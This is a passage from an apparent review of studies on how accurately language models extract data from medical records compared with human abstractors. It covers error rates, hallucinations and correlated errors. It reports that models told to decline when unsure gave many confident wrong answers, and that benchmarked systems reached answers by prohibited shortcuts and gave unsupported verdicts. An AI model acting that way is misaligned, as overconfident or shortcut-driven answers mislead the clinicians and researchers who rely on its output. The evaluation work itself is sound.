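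The 1% and 25% rates differ partly because Puttkammer and colleagues counted wrong or misplaced content separately. The stroke models also wrote summaries instead of filling in fields, and they were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning may also have caused some of the errors. In 17 of the 100 test reports, the findings didn't include the score that doctors use to rate the restored blood flow. If the training reports had similar gaps and the radiologists' conclusions supplied the score anyway, the models would have learned to state things that weren't in the findings.

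### Test cases and real reports

Accuracy is highest on reports with a fixed layout. In *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?* (2026), every value extracted with an ordinary prompt from 20 eye-testing machine printouts was correct. People who copied the values by hand were 95% to 100% accurate. Short questions about standard findings are nearly as easy. In *Extraction of clinical findings from mammography and breast ultrasound reports* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, answered 116 yes/no questions on 29 reports with one false positive and one false negative. Both studies are too small to show a low error rate with confidence.

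The six-centre study also found that models did better on reports with a clearer structure. In the German archive, the model chose exactly the right template or templates for 83.0% of reports on a single region of the body but only 29.7% of reports on several.

But a standard format doesn't guarantee good results. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, studied breast cancer reports that pathologists write by following a checklist. They first tested seven models on 864 artificial cases, about half of which contained no correct value for the field in question. They then used 90 real reports in which experts had annotated 6,651 values. The table shows five of the models.

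| Model | Recall on artificial cases | Recall on real reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% |

Even the best model omitted or incorrectly extracted about nine values per real report. Hart and Bergamaschi describe all of these values as missed. The study can't show how often the models invented values in real reports, because the experts annotated only the fields that had a value.

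For the artificial cases, the paper mentions 21 false positives by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its results table gives an accuracy of 99.0%, which would mean only about nine errors of any kind. Some of the cases were quite unlike a real report. One gave the tumour site as "Found number 8". The expected answer was 8 cm from the nipple, but the model recorded the tumour at 8 o'clock, because doctors often describe positions in the breast that way.

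### Near misses

Exact matching can make a model look worse than it is. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) extracted how narrow each coronary artery was from CT reports, on a six-step scale from 0% to 100%. They compared three open models, and Llama 3.3 70B agreed best with the radiologists who had annotated the reports. In the main analysis, the extracted step was wrong for 110 of 1,077 arteries (10.2%), but 103 of these errors were off by only one step. Counting those 103 as correct would lower the error rate to 0.65%.

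Whether an error of one category should count depends on where it falls. The study treats most arteries as obstructed from 70% narrowing, so recording "50–69%" instead of "70–99%" changes the diagnosis, but confusing "1–24%" with "25–49%" doesn't.

Merging answer categories can hide errors. Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Clinical Abstraction in Pulmonary Embolism Registries*, tested models on CT reports of patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs. Following the registry's conventions, they gave a finding the same label whether it was absent, uncertain or not mentioned, so confusing these three would not lower a model's score.

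### Model size

Alwakeel and colleagues tested language models on 250 reports from a public dataset and 250 from Duke University's hospitals, each labelled by two clinicians. Accuracy was 83% for Llama 3 8B, 91% for the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B and 96% for two versions with 70 billion parameters. The largest gains were on less common findings. For a saddle embolus, a clot that straddles the point where the main lung artery divides, accuracy rose from 65% to 100%. Even the smallest model was at least 90% accurate at identifying the side of the clot.

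Small models may not have misread the reports as often as this suggests. When Llama 3 8B and a second model, Phi-4 14B, gave different results, about 80% of the differences came from output that the software couldn't read. That is roughly 16% to 19% of all labels, about as many as Llama 3 8B got wrong. Most of its errors therefore seem to have been formatting failures, which are less dangerous than plausible wrong values because the software can detect them and try again.

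Above a certain size, more parameters seem to make little difference. In the study by Spaanderman and colleagues, models with over 150 billion parameters scored an average of 0.78, and those with 4 to 40 billion scored 0.77. The smallest models, with under 4 billion, scored only 0.57. Specialised medical models scored 0.73, lower than general models of similar size. On the breast cancer reports, DeepSeek-R1 did better with 14 billion parameters than with 70 billion.

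Task and scoring can affect results more than the choice of model. Llama 3.3 70B had very different results across four of these studies. The coronary figure applies to Llama 3.3 70B only if the main analysis also used that model, as the published numbers suggest.

| Study | Measure | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Alwakeel and colleagues, lung clots | Accuracy on yes/no labels | 96% |
| Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues, coronary arteries | Exact match on a six-step scale | 90% |
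| Goodman‐Meza and colleagues, injecting drug use | Sensitivity for one label | 82% |
| Hart and Bergamaschi, breast cancer | Exact match on values present in the report | 62% |

Phi-4 14B was the most accurate model on the lung clots, at 98%, but the second worst on the breast cancer reports. A clinic therefore can't rely on a model's score from another hospital's task.

### The newest models

Most studies test models that are already old when the results appear. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, from October 2026, tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, small models from 2024 and 2025. Without worked examples, GPT-4o mini was right in only 56% to 60% of the cases where it recorded a result for HER2, a protein that helps determine breast cancer treatment. These figures are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform now.

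No published study seems to compare the leading models released in the second half of 2026 with human answers on single reports. The closest is Mallick and Roy's study from November 2026, which included the recent GLM-5.3-flash. They extracted 25 fields from 1,113 pathology reports on mouth cancer and compared the results with a database that the hospital maintained as patients came in. GLM-5.3-flash was 98.6% accurate, against 91.8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B. If GLM-5.3-flash's errors were independent across fields, it would get about 70% of reports entirely right. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the database, as Nachbar and colleagues found with theirs.

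*One state, many questions* (2026) used gpt-6-luna, a model from the GPT-6 family, to extract 17 fields from 8,138 pathology reports. Claude Sonnet 5.5, another recent model, repeated the extraction on 320 of them. Where both recorded a value for a categorical field, they agreed in 97% to 100% of reports, with 8 contradictions in 1,100 pairs of values. Almost all their disagreements were about whether the report gave a value, which was also the main difficulty for Llama 3.1 with brain infarcts two years earlier. No person checked which model was right in these cases, and the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models made.

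## Error rates across whole patient records

Some fields can't be filled in from a single report. Suppose the patient with the growing nodule has a PET-CT in April 2026 and a biopsy in May, and an oncologist writes in June that the cancer "came to light in March". If the registry dates diagnosis from the biopsy that confirmed the cancer, the correct date is in May. A model has to find the biopsy report, recognise that it was the first to confirm cancer, and reject the other dates, which are also real dates from the patient's record.

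Negative findings also become harder to extract correctly. A model can check a single report for mention of a heart attack, but to record that a patient has never had one, it needs to check years of notes, and a single letter from another clinic mentioning one could make the answer wrong.

### The cardiac registry study

Matheson and colleagues began with a pilot at one hospital, using the records of three patients with implanted heart devices. For each of 168 registry questions, a model listed every document that might contain the answer. Questions about the patient's history and risk factors had 89 candidate documents per patient on average, and the model marked only 42% of them as sufficient for an answer. Experienced abstractors used these lists to decide which types of document the model should receive for each question.

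The main test took place at a second hospital, with 25 patients and a different registry, which covers cardiac catheterisation and procedures to open blocked heart arteries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, answered the simpler ones. Not all of the 232 questions applied to every patient, so 4,214 answers were needed across the 25 patients. Two certified abstractors had independently answered the same questions, agreeing on about 98% and settling the rest by discussion. Of the models' answers, 87% matched the abstractors' final answer exactly, 2% contained the right value along with other text, and 9% were wrong, or about 15 per patient. The models declined to answer 1%.

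Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much interpretation each required. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Category | Example | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event | Whether the patient received a drug | 62 | 96.1% |
| Presence of a condition | Diabetes | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | Date of birth | 18 | 93.7% |
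| Measurement | Haemoglobin | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | Reason for the catheterisation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of an event | Time of arrival at the hospital | 4 | 62.0% |

The models made no errors on diabetes, high blood pressure, sex or date of birth. They gave the right reason for catheterisation in only 3 of the 25 patients. To code this reason, an abstractor has to combine the patient's symptoms, heart tracing and blood tests with the doctors' account. They got the time of arrival right for 5 patients. The ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the ward nurse may each write down a different time, and the registry accepts only one.

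Use of the simpler model can't explain the low scores on hard questions, because the stronger model presumably answered those. The amount of text may explain some of them. For most questions the models received selected types of document, but for three of the four timing questions they received the entire record. The timing average also depends heavily on the question about time of arrival. Without that question, the average would be 76%, about the same as for clinical interpretation. The study therefore shows much lower scores on questions that need interpretation, but it is weak evidence that timing questions are harder still.

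The prompt told the models to decline when unsure, but they declined only 43 times and gave roughly 380 wrong answers. They never declined to give the reason for the catheterisation, although they got it wrong for 22 patients. They did better on whether the patient was due to have bypass surgery after discharge, where the published scores imply that they declined for 6 of 24 patients and were wrong about only one. But even on the timing questions, they declined only 4.9% of the time.

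A reader who looks only at recall could miss this problem. Matheson and colleagues report 100% recall on the reason for the catheterisation because they count only declined answers as misses. Recall would be 12% under the usual definition, which also counts a wrong value as a miss because the correct value was not extracted.

### Two averages from the same answers

Overall accuracy in the study was 89.6% when every answer had equal weight and 84.0% when every question had equal weight. Suppose a registry had only two questions. One applies to 25 patients and the model gets 24 right (96%), while the other applies to 2 patients and the model gets 1 right (50%). The model is right on 25 of the 27 answers, or 93%, but the average of its accuracies on the two questions is 73%.

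In the cardiac registry, the easy questions tended to apply to nearly every patient. The 157 questions with at least 20 answers had a mean accuracy of 91.5%. The mean over all 232 questions was 84.0%, so the other 75 must have averaged about 68%. Those 75 were almost a third of the questions but apparently accounted for less than a tenth of the answers, so they hardly affected the average over all answers.

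A hospital can use the 89.6% average to estimate how many corrections to expect. The average would mislead a researcher who studies an uncommon complication, because the models were wrong most often on the fields that apply only to patients with that complication. Developers can also raise the average by improving on common, easy questions without improving on rare ones.

### Whether the hard questions have a right answer

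If experts disagree about a question, a model's low score on it may be a poor measure of the model's ability. Matheson and colleagues doubt that such disagreement explains their results, because the abstractors agreed 98% of the time. They concede that this figure is an average over many easy questions, and they didn't record agreement for each category.

A rough calculation supports them. Agreement of 98% leaves about 84 disagreements, and the 26 questions on interpretation and timing had about 650 answers. If every disagreement had fallen on those questions, the abstractors would have agreed on about 87% of them, while the models were right on about 74%. The objection is harder to rule out for a single question, because the abstractors could in principle have disagreed about the reason for the catheterisation for all 25 patients.

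The sample had only 25 patients, so each error lowers a question's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The models made no errors on 61 of the 157 questions, but a question with 25 correct answers out of 25 could still have a true error rate of about 11%. All the patients in the main test came from one hospital.

Carta Healthcare conducted the study, and its own abstractors set the standard. Two of the study's authors work for the company, and the other two advise it. The abstractors finalized their answers before anyone looked at the models' output, so they could not adjust the standard to make the models look worse. But two abstractors who work for the same company may agree more often than abstractors in general.

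### Cancer records

Researchers in Finland got better results with an older model. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients. The researchers put each patient's entire record into the prompt and asked up to 21 questions about breast cancer, such as which side the tumour was on and whether it had spread. Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, was the most accurate, at 95.3%.

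The records were much shorter than most, with a median length of 1,792 words. They covered a median of 14 years, but the authority that supplied them had included only information relevant to breast cancer. The prompt also listed the possible answers.

The choice of questions probably raised the score too. One oncologist wrote the reference answers, then wrote them again two months later without looking at the first set. The two sets differed on 242 of 1,927 questions (12.6%), and the researchers dropped those from the test. Questions that an expert answers inconsistently are likely to be hard for a model. If Llama had answered 80% of the dropped questions correctly, for example, its overall accuracy would have been about 93%.

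Software graded the answers and marked 78 of Llama's as wrong. An oncologist then reviewed those 78:

| Oncologist's judgement | Answers | Share of all 1,664 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong, but not clinically significant | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong and clinically significant | 48 | 2.9% |

About three-quarters of the real errors were therefore clinically significant. The review could only lower the error count, because the oncologist didn't check the 1,586 answers that the software had accepted.

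Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked every question a second time in different words. Llama's two answers had the same meaning in 97.3% of cases. After expert review, 35 questions had a correct answer with one wording and a wrong answer with the other. In 16 of these, the wrong answer was clinically significant. The model's settings ensured that an identical prompt always produced an identical answer, so the change of wording must have caused these differences. A clinic that tests one wording and later edits it can't assume the measured accuracy still applies.

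As in the cardiac study, the difficulty depended on the question. Models generally did well on facts that a pathology report states outright. Average accuracy was lowest (62.8%) when models had to determine whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery, which requires putting two events in order. Accuracy on that question ranged from 4.7% for the worst model to 98.7% for the best.

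*Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction of Electronic Health Records* used far longer records, averaging 248 pages. Manghnani, Mo and colleagues, who work for Tempus, a company that supplies cancer data and genetic tests, compared a two-stage system with two abstractors on 222 lung cancer patients. In the first stage, search software picked the 16 passages most similar to the question, each 512 characters long and only a few pages in total, and GPT-4o answered from those. If GPT-4o couldn't answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the whole record.

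When the system and an abstractor both gave a value, they usually agreed. Measured by Gwet's AC1 and related coefficients, which have a maximum of 1, the system's agreement with each abstractor was between 0.92 and 1 for nearly all fields on diagnosis, demographics and biomarkers (test results that help doctors choose a treatment). Agreement was lowest for the first course of treatment, at about 0.85 for the drugs and 0.81 to 0.84 for the start date, even though dates within 30 days of each other counted as a match.

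These coefficients leave out every case in which only one side gave a value. The next table shows how often the system gave a value when both abstractors had found one, and when neither had.

| Fields | Both abstractors had a value | Neither abstractor had a value |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 91.8% | 7.5% |
| Diagnosis | 92.5% | 2.8% |
| Biomarkers tested by other laboratories | 84.0% | 38.5% |
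| First treatment | 88.8% | 2.9% |
| All | 90.3% | 31.4% |

The system missed about one value in ten. It found the right drugs for the first treatment in roughly three-quarters of patients, if the coefficients are close to the share of matching values. Most of the extra biomarkers were real results entered in the wrong field. The field was only for tests by other laboratories, but the system often entered Tempus's own results there.

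Another weakness of the design is that the second stage starts only when GPT-4o reports that it can't answer. If the 16 passages contain a plausible but outdated value, GPT-4o will probably give it, and neither model will read the page with the correct one.

### From single notes to cancer stage

Wong and colleagues used one system to extract findings from single notes and from whole patient histories. When a single note contained the answer, GPT-4o did well on some fields, with an F1 of 98.3 out of 100 for the biomarker PD-L1 and 99.4 for performance status, such as an ECOG score. For fields that depend on the whole history, average accuracy was 79.1% in a test on 2,918 patients with about 33,000 notes.

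| Field | GPT-4o | Model trained on 23,438 patients' records |
|---|---|---|
| Organ where the cancer began | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Exact site within the organ | 68.6% | 71.7% |
| Cell type | 74.3% | 80.9% |
| Extent of the tumour before treatment (clinical T) | 51.4% | 58.6% |
| Extent of the tumour found at surgery (pathologic T) | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Spread to distant organs before treatment (clinical M) | 92.4% | 95.2% |

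F1 and accuracy measure different things, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The drop is still large, and clinical T helps explain it. To assign clinical T, the model has to exclude everything written after treatment began, combine measurements from several reports, and apply a staging manual of more than 600 pages. The manual also changes, so identical tumours diagnosed in December and January may belong in different categories.

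Some of the errors may be due to missing records. The correct answers came from a cancer registry, whose staff could see records from several providers, while the models were given records from only one. If another hospital did the first scan, the models' notes may not have contained enough information to determine clinical T. The trained model's low score on the same field fits this explanation. But missing records can't account for all the errors, because GPT-4o scored 20 points higher than the trained model on pathologic T using the same patients. Wong and colleagues write that most clinical uses will still need human verification.

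### Longer records

In the Finnish study, Llama was only slightly less accurate on long records, scoring 96.4% on the shortest quarter and 93.8% on the longest. Saukkoriipi and colleagues point out that these groups also contained different patients and questions. Accuracy drops much more when a model's input limit is too low for the longer records. The Finnish-language model Poro 2 70B, which accepts only 8,192 tokens, scored 92.6% on the shortest quarter and 6.2% on the longest.

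Models are sometimes more accurate when they read less text. Wong and colleagues tested how well an earlier version of GPT-4 found the exact site of a tumour, using only patients whose notes fitted into one prompt. Its accuracy was 63.5% when it read short summaries of the notes and 62.1% when it read the notes themselves. For breast cancer, which has more complicated rules, the figures were 52.5% and 48.7%.

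The best evidence on very long records comes from a Stanford study, *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026), which used 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. The 68 patients had a median of 400 notes, and one had 9,319. A model drafted the questions and answers from the notes, and physicians checked them. The tested models answered in free text, and an automated judge counted how many facts from the reference answer each response included.

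Claude Opus 4.7 did best, including 78% of the facts on average. GPT-5.4 included 72%, and several open models included 74%. These figures probably understate the models' performance slightly, because a doctor could reasonably leave out some of the facts that the judge counted as missing. Cahoon and colleagues generated several acceptable answers to the same question and found that scoring against only one underestimated the models.

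Claude Opus 4.7 must have left out many facts that were in text it could read, although Roberts and colleagues expected failed searches to be the main limit on such tools. For 445 of the 508 questions, all the supporting facts appeared in the most recent 180,000 tokens of the record, which every model could read in full. Even if Claude Opus 4.7 had missed every fact for the other 63 questions, that would account for only about 12 of the 22 missing percentage points.

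Search worked better than Roberts and colleagues feared. When software selected passages similar in meaning to the question, models read 69% less text than when given as many recent notes as would fit, and their recall was as high or higher. Letting a model run its own searches didn't improve on this, and it lowered Claude Opus 4.7's recall by 8 points compared with reading the recent notes.

These were open questions, so the models had to decide what was worth mentioning, as they do in a summary. The 22% is therefore not an estimate of how many fields an extraction system would miss.

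### Invented findings in long records

Cahoon and colleagues also checked for made-up facts. In a sample of 50 questions, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers. Much of the information that appeared in the models' answers but not in the reference answers was true but unnecessary.

The rate was much higher for an AI summary feature from Epic, a major supplier of electronic record systems, which Bodanki and colleagues evaluated in a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they split 671 summaries into 40,452 separate statements and ran an automated detector, which flagged 11.79% of the statements as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

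Physicians checked the detector's verdicts on 295 statements from five summaries and agreed with about 97% of them. If the same held for all the summaries, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 9% (if every disagreement was a false alarm) to about 15% (if every one was a missed hallucination). Five summaries are too few to narrow this range. A detector of this kind may also flag real findings with a wrong date or status, so the nearly one in eight facts that Yesil Science calls "fabricated" may not all be invented.

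The two results may differ because of the models, the definitions of a hallucination or the notes that the models received. Epic's tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. It may have missed less than 94% of the findings, because notes repeat each other and many are irrelevant to a summary. Fuchs and colleagues deliberately kept only about a fifth of each patient's reports for their cancer registry work. But a model that receives one note in seventeen will often get a test order without the result, or a suspected diagnosis without the later note that ruled it out.

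The tool's output also varied. When it wrote a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. The Finnish questions had fixed answers and produced far more consistent results, which is a reason to prefer a schema to a summary when the data will go into a database. Physicians were also divided about an earlier tool, built on the original GPT-4, and marked 75 of the 208 summaries in the study by Kahl and colleagues as negative.

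### How far the tested models lag

Most of these systems are old. The main results of the Finnish, Tempus and Universal Abstraction studies come from models released in 2024. The cardiac registry study is more recent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or* (2026). Claude Haiku 3.5, which answered the simpler registry questions, dates from 2024.

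The newer models are probably better at this work. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which tests models on 333 clinical tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all four measures. But these were not extraction tasks, and no published study seems to have compared either newer model with human abstractors on whole records.

In the nearest test, *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (August 2026) gave 16 AI systems, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, 750 cases from a public hospital dataset. Each case included a question that an auditor might ask, such as whether staff had followed a protocol or whether an event had occurred within a certain period. The systems searched the patient's record and the relevant policies, which included the rules for the SEP-1 sepsis measure. They could answer "yes" or "no", or call the case indeterminate,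 either because data were missing or the medical evidence was ambiguous.

The best system was right in 76.1% of cases and the worst in 65.3%. Some correct answers came from poor investigations. When Chatrath and colleagues stopped giving credit for answers reached by a prohibited shortcut, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the systems' ranking changed.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 89.6% from the cardiac registry. Audit questions need more interpretation than most registry fields, and the reference answers came from a panel of models, which the researchers checked against clinicians' judgements on a subset of cases. But the newer systems also had trouble abstaining, as the models in the cardiac study did. All 16 were more likely to give a definite verdict when the record didn't support one than to withhold one when it did.

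## Whether human abstractors are more accurate

The first argument for dropping the record-by-record check is that people make mistakes too. Researchers often use data that one abstractor entered and nobody else checked. On this view, if a model makes no more errors than that abstractor, its output needs no more checking than the abstractor's. Estevez and colleagues rely on a similar comparison when they score each variable against expert abstraction.

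Some results support the claim that models are as accurate as human abstractors. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Microsoft Copilot extracted data from the notes of 26 patients who had radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. It matched two reviewers' agreed answers on 72 of 78 pain scores and 49 of 52 ratings of improvement, and every difference was small. It also found a pain score that the reviewers had missed. Whether such results are enough depends on how often abstractors are usually wrong, and on whether a model with the same error rate needs only the same amount of checking.

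### How often abstractors are wrong

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. On average, 6.57% of the fields people abstracted from medical records were wrong. When people only typed data from a completed form into a database, the error rate was 0.29%. Most abstraction errors therefore probably arise from searching and interpreting the record rather than from typing.

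Individual results varied widely around the average, from 70 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields (0.7% to 27.8%). In a quarter of the results, at least 9% of fields were wrong. Some of this variation comes from scoring rules, such as how closely dates must match and whether empty fields count towards the total. According to Garza and colleagues, these rules alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more.

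The pooled figure may be too low, because researchers who find a high error rate in their own data have little reason to publish it. It may also be too high for current work, because the review covers only the period before electronic forms that warn abstractors about impossible values became common. Nachbar and colleagues recently reported a similar figure, having had to correct about 7.5% of their routine database entries, though for only ten patients.

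### A study that trained and checked its abstractors

Abstractors can achieve error rates well below 6.57%. *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 30 US sites abstracted the records of about 1,800 newborns with opioid withdrawal. Before the work began, the organisers wrote a guide to where in the record abstractors should look for each item, and where to look next if it wasn't there. They trained every abstractor and set a maximum error rate of 4.93%.

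Each site stopped after its first three cases so that a second abstractor there could extract data from the same cases without seeing how the first had found the answers. Software then listed every difference. In a video call with the coordinating centre, both abstractors checked each difference against the record and decided whether the first abstractor had made an error. The site later repeated this check on one random case in every 25. A site that exceeded the limit had to check three more cases, and if it failed again, its abstractors had to retrain. Twelve of the 30 sites needed at least one repeat.

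The analysis covers 215 double-abstracted cases. The abstractors' answers differed in 2,394 places, and 573 of these were errors by the first abstractor. The error rate depends heavily on which of these numbers goes on top and which fields go underneath:

| What counts as an error | Share of all 48,880 fields | Share of the 18,843 filled-in fields |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error by the first abstractor (573) | 1.2% | 3.0% |
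| Any difference between the two abstractors (2,394) | 4.9% | 12.7% |

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) combined the sites' separate error rates in a follow-up paper, *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, and got 1.04% of all fields and 2.57% of filled-in fields. They compare both with the 6.57% from the older papers and conclude that training and checks are associated with far fewer errors.

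That is probably right, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The older papers used a mixture of counting rules, so neither 1.04% nor 2.57% is directly comparable. The newer study also had no control group, and its organisers asked the sites to use their most experienced staff. Because the reviewers looked only at differences between the two abstractors, they could not detect a mistake that both had made.

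The error rate fell by about half a percentage point with each round of checks. Abstractors may have learned from the calls, but only sites with many cases reached the later rounds, and those sites may have been more accurate from the start.

The abstractors in this study were good, and a second person still repeated about 12% of their cases. If a model is to be treated the same way, people should check a sample of its records throughout the project. Most projects do far less checking. In a review that Garza and colleagues cite, only 3 of 36 studies reported measuring and controlling their abstraction errors. A model that matches an unchecked abstractor may be no worse than current practice, but nobody knows how accurate that practice is.

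### Why human accuracy varies so much

Zozus and colleagues found 292 distinct factors in the literature that affect the accuracy of abstraction. They sorted those they could validate into four groups: the record, the methods and tools, the working environment and the people. When they asked experienced abstractors what affects accuracy, credentials came up most often. Several abstractors also mentioned interruptions, which none of the 155 reviewed articles discussed.

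Experience helps partly because abstractors who know a hospital's records know where to look. Many abstractors in the newborn study were nurses who had cared for such infants. They had more trouble with items that staff could record as free text in various places than with drug doses, which usually had their own fields.

Instructions matter because two careful people can read the same field definition differently. In the newborn study, some of the errors found in the checks came from ambiguities in the guide, and the organisers rewrote it. People also tire after long hours of comparing text. Research assistants in *EndoExtract* (Li, Deslandes and Zhao, 2026) described this fatigue, as well as confusion when radiologists used different terms for the same thing.

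Even experts disagree when the record is unclear. In Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026), *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, two orthopaedic surgeons and a chiropractor calculated the Charlson index from the diagnosis lists of 200 patients. The index helps predict the risk of death from a patient's age and other diseases. Any two of them gave exactly the same score for 84% to 89% of patients. They agreed on all the healthiest patients and least often on the sickest, whose lists might include kidney disease without its stage or diabetes without its complications.

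Human accuracy in other studies ranges from 68% for the unaided clinicians in the bowel disease study by Neuse and colleagues to 98.4% for the research assistant who read endometriosis reports. The two cardiac registry abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers. A model that is right 90% of the time would be much more accurate than those clinicians but less accurate than the research assistant, so "as accurate as a person" means little unless the comparison uses the same fields, the same records and the abstractors whom the model would replace.

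### Comparisons on the same records

The best evidence for the claim comes from the simple task of identifying patients who had lived in a nursing home or similar facility in the past year, which makes them more likely to carry drug-resistant bacteria. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), trained reviewers at Johns Hopkins Hospital each read a share of 1,067 admission notes, and GPT-4 Turbo, a model now more than two years old, read all of them.

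With the final prompt, the model disagreed with the reviewers on 44 notes. The researchers reread those notes and decided that the model had been right on 37. In most of those 37, the reviewer had missed a patient's stay in a facility. If those decisions are correct, and the model and reviewers were right wherever they agreed, 81 patients had lived in a facility. The reviewers found 46 of them and the model found 80.

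The result may depend as much on these reviewers as on the model. At a second group of hospitals, two of the researchers read the notes, and Goodman and colleagues attribute most of the 23 disagreements there to errors by the model.

*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* reports that a model recorded 41 survival events in breast cancer records, while manual review recorded 11. The paper suggests that reviewers who process many charts start to work mechanically and miss deaths mentioned in unexpected places. That is plausible, but the higher count is better only if the extra events are real. The model did worse on cancer stage, which was missing for 12.2% of patients with the model and 3.1% with manual review.

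The human experts were more accurate than the models on the Charlson index. The best open model, gpt-oss-120b, matched the experts' agreed score for 78.5% of patients. The experts re-examined the other 43 cases and judged the model right in 11, their own score right in 22, and the diagnosis list too vague to settle the remaining 10. GPT-5's results were broadly similar. The experts knew which score was theirs, which may have biased them toward it. The models were also compared with an answer agreed on by three people, while most projects have only one abstractor per chart.

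These studies show that human abstractors are not always more accurate than large language models. Which is more accurate depends on the field being extracted, so the results do not support a general policy of skipping checks.

### The same error rate, different errors

A model and an abstractor with the same accuracy may make mistakes that differ in how harmful they are and how easy they are to find. In the endometriosis study by Li and colleagues, the research assistant mostly broke data-entry rules, while the model more often entered plausible values with the wrong meaning.

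An abstractor and a model with the same error rate can leave different numbers of errors in the data after software checks it. Suppose each gets 20 of 1,000 fields wrong, an error rate of 2%. If 15 of the abstractor's errors break a format rule, software can flag them for correction, and 5 wrong values remain. If only 5 of the model's errors break a rule, 15 remain, three times as many.

Garza and colleagues point out that human abstractors also pick wrong but plausible values from records, and that these errors can be found only by checking the record again. People also have weaknesses that models mostly lack. *Beyond human gold standards* compared people and models at extracting the number of participants from summaries of clinical trials. When the summary gave only the size of each treatment group, so that the reader had to add them up, accuracy was 23 percentage points lower for individual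 reviewers and 3 to 6 points lower for the models.

### Errors that repeat

If one of a hospital's twenty abstractors misunderstands a field, only that person's charts are affected, but a model that misinterprets a field does so in every chart. In the cardiac registry study by Matheson and colleagues, the models got the reason for catheterisation wrong for 22 of 25 patients and history of heart attack wrong about a third of the time.

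Repeated errors don't average out. Suppose the lung clinic wants the average size of its patients' nodules, and 5% of the recorded sizes are wrong by 5 mm. If many abstractors make unrelated slips, about half of the wrong sizes will be too large and half too small. The typical error in the average will then be 5 × √0.05 ÷ √n mm, which shrinks as the number of reports, n, grows. If a model sometimes records the previous size of a growing nodule, all of its wrong sizes will be too small, and the average will be too low by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 mm, however many reports there are.

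| Reports | Typical error from unrelated slips | Expected error from the repeated fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 mm | 0.25 mm |
| 10,000 | 0.011 mm | 0.25 mm |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 mm | 0.25 mm |

More data nearly eliminate the first kind of error and do nothing about the second.

Human errors cancel out like this only if they are as likely to go in one direction as the other. Often they aren't, since different people can all overlook the same kind of sentence. The reviewers at Johns Hopkins missed 35 facility stays and wrongly recorded 2, so the share of patients from such facilities was 4.5% in their data and about 7.6% after correction.

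Independent abstractors are still valuable for finding errors. If two abstractors each get 5% of fields wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of fields, so comparing their answers would expose nearly every error. Running one model twice would expose far fewer. When Goodman and colleagues repeated their first prompt on five consecutive days, the answers were almost identical, with a kappa of 0.98.

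Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because models can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose among these at random, but two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, which suggests that better models won't solve the problem by themselves.

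In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 80% of the time would have been right on more than 99% of questions. These were exam-style questions, and the overlap could be smaller or larger on clinical notes.

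Two human reviewers can also make the same mistake, as sometimes happened in the trial-summary study, and an ambiguous guide can mislead a whole team. But double review removed most of the reviewers' trouble with addition. After two people extracted each number and an adjudicator settled the differences, the 23-point gap shrank to about 3 points.

### Finding and fixing a repeated fault

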